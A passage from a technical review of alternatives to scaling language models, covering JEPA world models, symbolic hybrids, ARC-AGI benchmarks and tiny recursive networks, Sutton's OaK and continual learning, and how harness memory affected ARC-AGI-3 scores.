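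The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. They gave the robot a task by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The system sampled many sequences of movements, predicted where each would lead, and kept those whose predicted encoding was closest to the photograph's. It sampled new sequences near the best ones, repeated this several times, made the first movement and planned again. This is LeCun's Mode-2, with distance from the goal as the quantity to minimize.

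They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tests it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the target. It picked up a cup and moved it to the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings before its final training, whereas V-JEPA 2's action predictor used about 23,000. Predicting encodings was also much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds of planning per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that planned in pixels.

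The exact percentages are uncertain because each laboratory ran only ten trials of each task, but the gap from Octo is large. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can plan with a world model learned mostly from watching. It provides much less evidence about the complete architecture, because the researchers did the configurator's job. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied separate photographs of the object in the gripper and of the object near its destination, and decided in advance when the system would switch from one goal to the next.

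The system also benefited a good deal from scale. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised its average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 4 percentage points, to 88.2 per cent. Its encoder and predictors were all transformers, so LeCun's alternative to language models keeps their basic network design but changes what the network predicts and how an agent uses the predictions.

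Researchers have since built more of the plan. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a single model that can either act directly or plan with its learned predictions, much like LeCun's two modes. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that planning improved this model's average performance, but is slow, requires someone to supply a goal, and has yet to be tested on real-world data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) kept V-JEPA's encoder and used a much larger collection of robot demonstrations. Its designers warn that the two methods are not directly comparable, so the effect of the extra data can't be separated from that of other changes.

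LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The company announced $1.03 billion of initial funding in March 2026. At the time, it had no product or research result of its own (LeMagIT, *Modèles monde*). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and the press not to expect quick revenue, because the project "starts with fundamental research" (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

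LeCun's predictions about language models have been less accurate than his predictions about video. In a 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a vastly larger GPT would not learn it. Language models soon answered such questions easily. He also wrote in the 2022 paper that giving such a model a goal dynamically was "essentially impossible". People now give models goals in ordinary sentences, and the models try out alternatives in their written reasoning. In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He underestimated how much people have written about the physical world, but he may still be right about skills that people can't put into words, such as controlling a hand.

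### Marcus on symbols and world models

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that a mind needs operations on variables, which neural networks do not have built in. He proposes a hybrid, with networks for perception and a symbolic system for reasoning. He also wants an explicit world model, meaning a lasting record of things and their properties that the system can inspect and update. An ordinary chess program, for example, stores what is on each of the 64 squares and updates that record after every move. Marcus pointed out in 2025 that language models still sometimes attempted illegal moves, even though their training data included the rules of chess and a great many games. He concluded that they had no reliable record of the board.

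Two experiments show how a network can have a world model and still make such mistakes. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, without giving it a description of the board. It almost never predicted an illegal move. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they edited that activity to flip a piece, its predictions changed to suit the new position. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in New York. The best network gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map implied by its directions contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent.

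Training can therefore produce a world model that nobody designed, which counts against Marcus's claim that engineers have to build one in. But the taxi network supports his complaint about reliability, since a driver with an accurate map would have driven around the closed streets.

LeCun doesn't think a separate symbolic system is needed. He treats reasoning as a search for the actions that minimize an objective function. When the choices are discrete, such as turning left or right, he would use a method like tree search. He leaves open whether this covers every kind of human reasoning.

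The International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day competition for high-school students, was a fairly direct test of symbolic machinery. In 2024, DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. After people translated the problems into a formal language, AlphaProof used a language model and a search procedure to find proofs, and a program checked every step. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a hand-built engine for geometric deduction. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold, and took up to three days on a problem. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day.

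A year after the hybrid systems succeeded, language models outperformed them without using a formal language or a built-in proof checker. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and the companies published few details of the 2025 systems. Even so, the 2025 results show that mathematics at this level does not require a dedicated symbolic component. Formal systems still have one advantage, because a checked proof is certain to be valid. Marcus can also reply that many language models now write and run programs when they need exact answers, and he has described these combinations as the hybrids he asked for.

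### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough data or programming. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Simplified considerably, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

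If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, but one needs a hundred practice games and the other needs a million, the one that needs fewer games is more intelligent.

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. One rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The puzzles assume only simple ideas about objects, counting and geometry, which Chollet took from Spelke's work on core knowledge.

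Chollet thinks the missing part is a search over programs. Given a set of basic operations, such as copying a shape or filling an area, a system would look for a short program that turns every example input into its output. This is difficult because the number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. With 50 operations, there are about 6 million programs of four steps and 39 trillion of eight. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 6,561 eight-step programs would remain. Chollet left Google in late 2024 and co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this combination of learning and search.

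Making models larger did little to raise scores on Chollet's test. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent, and GPT-4.5, a much larger model, about 10. But in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the test's public puzzles. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and suggested that o3 was searching through programs written in natural language as it reasoned.

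The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The released version of o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, but the best systems passed 90 per cent in 2026. The foundation has since moved to interactive games with ARC-AGI-3.

Chollet was right that enlarging the models of 2024 would not solve his puzzles. The gains came mainly from training models to reason and giving them more time to reason. If their reasoning amounts to program search, he was also right about what they lacked, but the models learned it, whereas he expected that people would have to design it. The high scores are weaker evidence of intelligence as he defines it, because they don't measure how much experience a system needed. In late 2025 the foundation noticed that a Gemini model's reasoning matched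 the puzzles' number codes to the correct colours, although nobody had told it the code. It had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

### Small networks that repeat their work

Some tiny networks did well on ARC puzzles, which at first seemed to support the case for architecture. In June 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. The company reported that HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, higher than some language models thousands of times larger. HRM's brain-inspired design has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. The two modules alternate, and the network repeatedly revises its answer.

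The ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent, and then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about 5 percentage points. Repeated revision of the answer mattered much more, with just one revision raising the score by about 13 points. HRM had also trained on the worked examples in the puzzles it would be tested on, along with many altered copies of them. When the researchers trained it only on those examples, and on no other puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent on the public test, compared with 41 per cent after the full training. HRM was therefore mostly learning each puzzle separately and carried over little from one to another.

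In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters, which alternately updates a set of working notes and its current answer. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. She measured the effect of changing one choice at a time on very hard Sudoku puzzles:

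| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Final design | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Attention added | 74.7% |
| Backpropagation through only the last step of the repetition, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Restricting the learning algorithm hurt performance the most, while the supposed hierarchy hurt it slightly. Attention hurt performance on small Sudoku grids but helped on larger ones. The useful part of the architecture was the loop, which lets a small network do much more calculation than a single pass allows. A transformer gets a similar benefit from writing out its reasoning.

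These networks are impressive for their size but very narrow. They can't hold a conversation, and they must train on a new puzzle's examples before attempting it. A later study found that TRM scored zero when given the wrong identifying label for a puzzle, which confirms how closely what it learned was tied to particular puzzles.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton's objection to language models is that they stop learning when people start using them. In 2025 he presented an alternative called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until it is within reach. Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives the five steps by which the agent is meant to form new abstractions. For a robot exploring a building, they might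 go as follows:

1. Construct a feature from what it already perceives, such as one that is active when a door is open.
2. Set itself the subtask of making the feature active.
3. Learn an option that achieves this, in this case a way to open doors.
4. Learn a model of the option, including how long it takes and what the robot can see afterwards.
5. Plan with that model, so that "open the door" becomes a single step in a longer plan.

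The robot can then build further features from the results, limited only by its computing power. Soar also created its own subgoals, but only when it got stuck on a task, whereas OaK creates subtasks to learn skills it may need later.

OaK also gives every weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves after an error, and the agent learns these step sizes as well. Sutton published a simple version of this in 1992, called IDBD. Suppose a system predicts a number by adding up inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$, and its prediction is too low by $\delta$. The method first adjusts the step size $\alpha_i$ and then the weight:

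$$\ln\alpha_i\leftarrow\ln\alpha_i+\theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

Here $h_i$ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and $\theta$ sets how quickly the step sizes change. The step size grows if the new error pushes the weight in the same direction as those recent changes, and shrinks if it pushes the other way. With $\alpha_i=0.1$, $\theta=0.5$, $x_i=1$ and $h_i=0.1$, an error of 1 raises the step size to about 0.105, while an error of −1 lowers it to about 0.095. Random noise pushes in both directions, so weights on irrelevant inputs gradually stop moving. Sutton described this as learning a bias, which in this report's terms means learning part of the inductive bias from experience.

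OaK contains no knowledge of any particular world, which is consistent with Sutton's Bitter Lesson. But he designed the five steps, the separate step sizes and the division into options, models and planning, and these stay fixed whatever the agent learns. By the usual definition, that makes OaK a cognitive architecture. It is also unfinished. According to the blogger galtay's notes on the talk, Sutton rated progress on its parts from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal", and some parts cannot be finished without better methods of continual learning.

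### The big world hypothesis and Oak Lab

Sutton and Khurram Javed justify continual learning with the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. An agent can't store a complete solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current situation.

Suppose an agent can store only one number and must predict a quantity that alternates between 0 and 1 every thousand steps. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. An agent that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new value is badly wrong just after a switch but soon recovers, and its average squared error is about 0.005. An agent with more memory could learn the pattern of switches and then predict every value correctly without further learning. The hypothesis is that the real world always contains more patterns than an agent can store.

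Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its environment, like a pattern in a cellular automaton, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. They reward the agent for behaviour that keeps getting more complex but that it can predict from its past experience. An agent that stops learning always does worse than it could under this objective. This result depends partly on the choice of objective, so it does not prove that every useful agent must keep learning.

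Their experiment is more informative about current methods. Ordinary deep networks had trouble continuing to adapt, while deep *linear* networks, which can represent only straight-line relationships, kept adapting better as they grew. Since linear networks can represent much less, the ordinary networks' trouble probably came from how they learned.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2024, when they trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With standard backpropagation, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early in the series to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. A method called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units, prevented the decline.

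Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, "totally curable". The experiment measured whether the network could still learn new tasks, not whether it remembered the old ones, so it does not establish his claim.

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026) reports that the new lab's algorithms learn from a stream of experience without storing or replaying any of it. The lab's first research post introduced NetworkIDBD, which adapts the 1992 method to neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in noisy data in the lab's own tests, while the noise overwhelmed the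 standard method. These are early tests of one component, and the lab has not yet shown an agent that learns a wide range of tasks this way.

Sutton also argues that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate what it produces, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 Olympiad results, because a model that writes a long proof without an outside checker has to detect its own false starts. Sutton could fairly answer that researchers have to find their own questions, whereas competition problems are clearly stated and have known solutions.

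### An "age of research"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, shares much of Sutton's view. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the two argued that agents will soon learn mainly from interacting with the world instead of from human data. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build such agents through reinforcement learning.

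LeCun accepts much less of this. Although he and Sutton both criticize language models, each rejects an essential part of the other's solution. LeCun argues that a reward carries little information because it is a single number, so an agent that learned only from rewards would need an enormous number of trials. In his design, the agent learns almost entirely by predicting what it observes. V-JEPA 2 has the same fault as a language model by Sutton's standard, because its encoder was frozen before the robot moved.

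Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field had been in an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (also quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is working on the problem, but he has not published its method.

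OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2026 talk that he would bet on finding another architecture that is "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes the remark as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. The remark doesn't show this, because Altman was only predicting where a large gain might come from. He also expected AI to help find the new architecture, which would make it partly a product of learning.

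### Learning on the job and learning from little

The critics' most specific predictions, about common sense, mathematics and abstract puzzles, have mostly either failed or come true only in the sense that language models needed an ability they could learn. Their complaints about continual learning and sample efficiency have held up better, partly because few tests measure either.

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its input, but its weights do not normally change while people use it, so it loses what it learned once the text is gone. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) lists long-term memory of earlier problems and solutions among the requirements for general intelligence. A model with fixed weights lacks this memory unless other software supplies it. Companies can retrain a model on recent data, but that is a separate operation and can damage older skills. A good test would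 place a system in an unfamiliar job for several months and measure whether it improved as much as a new employee, without forgetting what it already knew. A high score on a fixed set of questions is very weak evidence of this ability.

Sample efficiency is harder to judge because people count different things. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, according to Transformer, while a teenager needs tens of hours of practice. But the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and companies hold their cars to a much higher standard than newly licensed drivers have to meet. V-JEPA 2 looks very efficient if one counts only its 62 hours of robot video, but it first trained on a million hours of other video, and including those makes it look very inefficient. Language models similarly learn a new task from a few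 examples only after training on far more words than a child ever hears.

Even allowing somewhat for what evolution contributed to the child, today's language models appear to learn language far less efficiently than people. Nobody knows whether the cause is their architecture, their learning algorithm or the kind of data they receive. The critics' own systems do not yet resolve this. V-JEPA 2 needed more video than a person could watch in a lifetime, HRM and TRM learned only puzzles, and no complete version of OaK exists to test.

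## Memory and control software around a trained model, 2023 to 2026

A language model with fixed weights keeps nothing between requests, so its memory during a long task comes from the harness, the software that assembles each new input. Developers can measure how much the model and the harness each contribute by running one model in several harnesses or several models in one harness.

### One task, step by step

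Suppose a model has to play an unfamiliar computer game without being told the rules or the goal.

1. *Prompt.* The harness sends the model a list of permitted actions and the first picture, written as a grid of numbers that stand for colours.
2. *Action.* The model reasons privately and replies with an action, such as pressing button 1.
3. *Observation.* The harness presses the button in the game and adds the new picture to the conversation. A blue square has moved up by one cell.
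4. *Stored notes.* The model writes "button 1 moves the blue square up", and the harness saves the sentence for later requests.
5. *Summarised context.* The conversation eventually becomes too long. The harness can delete the oldest messages, or it can have the model write a summary to replace them, which developers call *compaction*.
6. *Next action.* The harness sends the summary, the notes and the latest picture, the model picks another button, and the cycle repeats.

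The conversation fills up quickly. A picture of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so a limit of 175,000 characters leaves room for about 42 pictures. A programming harness runs the same cycle, except that the actions are computer commands and the observations are their output.

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths described such systems in terms taken from Soar and similar designs:

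| Part of a cognitive architecture | In a language agent | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Information available for the current decision | Latest picture, recent moves, current notes |
| Episodic long-term memory | Records of past experience | A saved log of earlier games |
| Semantic long-term memory | Facts about the world | Saved rules that the agent can look up |
| Procedural long-term memory | The model's weights and the harness's code | Skill at reasoning, and the program that runs the cycle |
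| Decision cycle | Propose, evaluate and select an action, then carry it out | One pass through the steps above |

Sumers and colleagues also compared language models with production systems. A production replaces one string of symbols with another when its conditions match, while a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations of a string. They inferred that a language model, like a set of productions, needs a control structure around it. In Soar's decision cycle, hand-written or chunked rules propose what to do, whereas in a language agent the trained model makes most of the proposals. The paper provides a way to describe agents but does not show that agents with more of these parts work better.

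Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft in 2023, provided some early evidence that both the model and the software around it mattered. GPT-4 wrote short programs for jobs such as making a pickaxe, and the software saved the working ones in a library for reuse. When Guanzhi Wang and colleagues replaced the part that proposed the next job with a random choice, the agent obtained 93 per cent fewer kinds of item. It obtained 5.7 times as many kinds with GPT-4 writing the programs as with the weaker GPT-3.5. However, the part that proposed jobs was itself a prompt to GPT-4.

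### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small games like the one above as a successor to the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A player must explore, work out the goal, form a model of how the game behaves, and plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people given no instructions solved all 135 games.

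The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a capable first-time player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the machine needs $a$, the machine's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The value of $h$ comes from the second-best of ten people, and later levels count for more. A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1 per cent. Cutting a machine's actions from four times the human number to twice that number raises its score from 6 to 25 per cent, so modest gains in efficiency can look dramatic. The test counts only actions in the game, so a machine can reason for any length of time before each one without lowering its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that an average human tester would score about 48 per cent.

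Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two later models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. They often identified the immediate effect of an action correctly but used it to support a wrong account of how the whole game worked. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent.

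### Two models with and without their earlier reasoning

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry notes from one action to the next, but it discards the model's private reasoning after each action and deletes the oldest messages when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI objected that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its own products keep that reasoning. The company ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with the reasoning retained and the oldest messages summarized instead of deleted. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with and without these changes.

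| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, long history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's run) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's run) |

On the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, moving from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Changing the harness raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. Measuring that gain from 7.8, Sol's score on the semi-private games, exaggerates it. Astra's two scores come from the same games but from different settings for how much the model reasons. With the maximum setting in both harnesses, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent.

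TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though both the model and the harness differed. Comparing 99.9 with 38.3 per cent is fairer but still inexact, because the games and the testers differed.

Memory clearly helped both models, but which one gained more depends on the measure. Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by a little over half, which suggests that Sol, the weaker model, gained more. Astra gained far more relative to the room it had to improve, since retaining its reasoning removed 96 per cent of its shortfall from a perfect score and only 29 per cent of Sol's. Because scores on the test cannot exceed 100 per cent, these results cannot show which measure is better.

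Memory did not make up for the difference between the models. Sol scored well below Astra even when only Sol retained its reasoning, and Sol had the easier games, judging by its two scores in the Standard harness. But the difference between the models reflects everything OpenAI changed, possibly including the network architecture, so it does not measure the effect of the learning algorithm alone.

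Some of the improvement between models may also be specific to this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor and did worse than the predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Astra appeared even later, so the same doubt applies to it.

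Chollet accepted OpenAI's general point about memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allows general settings that any customer can use. The software that raised these scores was also very simple. It kept and summarised a record, while the model did the exploration and planning.

### Reasoning effort

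Developers can choose how much a model reasons before each reply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for complete runs. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, and "memory" means that the harness kept Astra's reasoning and summarised long histories:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, memory | Cost, Standard | Cost, memory |
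|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on its reasoning effort. More reasoning also made the run cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. In the harness that retained its earlier reasoning, the effort setting hardly affected the score. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent there with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

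Much of the reasoning in the Standard harness probably went into rediscovering what Astra had already worked out. OpenAI saw this with Sol, which reasoned less before each move once it could use its earlier conclusions. At the "none" setting there should have been little private reasoning to keep, so the fuller history and the summaries probably account for much of that result. Extra calculation and better memory can partly replace each other here, but better memory used fewer tokens. Where Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort, keeping the reasoning cut the number of tokens by 49 per cent.

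Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed in a maximum-effort run that retained its reasoning. ARC Prize still declined to call the system generally intelligent, because the games are small and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A game is also much shorter than a job, and Astra's weights did not change while it played. The result shows that a text record can support learning over hundreds of moves, but not that it could do so over months.

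### Symbolic models of the games

Before Astra, people had achieved high scores by designing much more of the harness. With a harness hand-built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the researchers knew but zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize took these results as evidence that the model could read the pictures and use the controls well enough, and that the designers' strategy did not transfer.

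*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes Schema, a harness for finding a game's rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues did not build the rules of any particular game into it. The model identifies the objects in the picture and which of their properties matter, then writes the game's rules as a computer program. The system tests the program against every move made so far, runs it to plan, and revises it when a prediction fails.

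With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.3 per cent in the Standard harness and 38.3 per cent with its reasoning retained. If the result is sound, an explicit world model and a planning procedure more than doubled the score achieved with memory alone. But ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the designers could study the public games while they worked. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with more reasoning and kept the better score, which raises the average even if the harness is no better.

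Astra seems to do something similar without being told to. ARC Prize observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the game state and planning moves. In one game, its notes listed the level, the direction of a central hub and the length of each moving part, and matched each operation to its exact controls. Opus 5 had earlier written algebraic notation and equations for reflections during its games.

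In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly created and used symbolic world models. He called his reaction very tentative and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus has a good case that symbolic models are useful for this kind of task. Models that scored below 1 per cent formed false pictures of the games, and the systems with the highest scores wrote down explicit rules. However, Marcus has also argued that engineers need to build symbolic machinery in, and Astra is evidence against that. The Standard harness gave it somewhere to keep notes but no language to write them in. Little is known about how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so it may contain a symbolic component that OpenAI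 has not disclosed. If it doesn't, it learned to write symbolic models during training, probably with much help from the mathematics and computer programs that people have written.

Astra's notes do not show how it chooses its moves, because a model can write down a rule and then act on something else. An experimenter could test whether Astra follows its notes by changing one rule and checking whether the moves change to match, much as researchers edited the Othello network's internal representation of the board.

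### When a bare loop is enough

In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, the programmer Stanislav Zmiev (2026) argues that most harness design is wasted, and lists techniques that he thinks newer models made unnecessary. In his view, careful prompts asking for intermediate steps became unnecessary when OpenAI's o1 learned to reason on its own, and separate planning modes became unnecessary when GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks. He thinks elaborate workflows now make the best models perform worse, because rules written in advance cannot cover every situation.

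Zmiev's evidence includes a test by the programmer Dan Luu, who had agents write a version of the data-compression program Zstd with 26 different instructions about testing. Agents given no extra instructions did well above average, and some popular sets of instructions did worse. Zmiev also reports that on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the very simple agent mini-SWE-agent did as well as or better than Claude Code and Codex CLI, the much richer harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. He gives no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how large or consistent the difference was.

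Earlier results from SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent fit his account. SWE-agent, released in 2024, gave a model special commands for searching and editing code. With GPT-4 Turbo it fixed 18 per cent of a set of real software faults, compared with 11 per cent for the same model using only ordinary computer commands. In 2025 its developers released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and uses only ordinary commands. With Claude Sonnet 4 it fixed about 65 per cent of another set of faults, while the full SWE-agent fixed about 67 per cent with the same model. The special commands helped the stronger model much less than they had helped the weaker one.

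A method can add fewer percentage points to a better model's score and still remove a similar share of its errors, though. In 2022, taking a vote among many answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cognition Lives*, repeated the test with a later and better model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and voting raised its score from 90.5 to 94.1 per cent. Voting removed about 41 per cent of PaLM's errors and 38 per cent of Qwen's. It helped much less on their own test problems, where Qwen tended to make the same mistake every time.

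Zmiev's examples are also compatible with the results on ARC-AGI-3. Even mini-SWE-agent has a decision cycle and keeps the whole history of commands and results in the model's input. Detailed direction about how to do the work, such as when to plan or test, seems to become unnecessary. Access to tools and a record of earlier work stay useful because a model with fixed weights can't supply them itself. Zmiev also accepts that smaller models still benefit from many of the older workflows, and that people need some way to tell an agent what they want.

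ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as happened when models learned to write out their reasoning without a special prompt. If so, a harness can be valuable for a year or two even if it mainly shows developers what to train models to do.

### Functions that training did not supply

Arrabal-Campos and colleagues investigated which functions of a cognitive architecture emerge from training and which have to be programmed. They built a small but complete system from a transformer of 4 to 6 million parameters, a reasoning block that could repeat its calculation up to 24 times, a memory, and a module for judging how much each problem mattered. Each problem was to find the combined result of several rearrangements of five items, and longer sequences of rearrangements needed more repetitions.

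The reasoning block learned through training how to solve the problems and when to stop. When the researchers moved its internal state from one problem to another partway through, the answer followed the transplanted state in 83 to 92 per cent of cases, so the block was carrying out the calculation.

Deciding which problems deserved more calculation did not emerge. The researchers made 15 per cent of the problems worth eight points and the rest worth one, and marked the valuable ones with a pair of matching symbols. They connected this information to the stopping mechanism and trained the whole system, but it spent no more calculation on valuable problems than on others. A short program did much better. For each problem it chose the number of repetitions $n$ that maximised

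$$s\,p(n)-\lambda n$$

where $s$ is the value of the problem, $p(n)$ is the estimated chance of solving it in $n$ repetitions, and $\lambda$ is the price of one repetition. Suppose four more repetitions would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, at a price of 0.1 each. On an eight-point problem they add 2.4 points for a cost of 0.4 and are worth buying. On a one-point problem they add 0.3 and are not.

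| Method, with the same average amount of calculation | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Same number of repetitions for every problem | 46.7% |
| More repetitions for harder problems | 54.6% |
| The program above | 69.8% |

The researchers found that measurement error explained most of the further gain from letting the system decide when to stop, which had raised its score to 92.1 per cent. When the system stopped by itself, its answer came from a weighted mixture of all its internal states, which its output layer had been trained to read, whereas when the researchers set the number of repetitions, the answer came from the last state alone. Once they read the answers the same way in both cases, adjusting the number of repetitions to each problem added only about a tenth of a percentage point.

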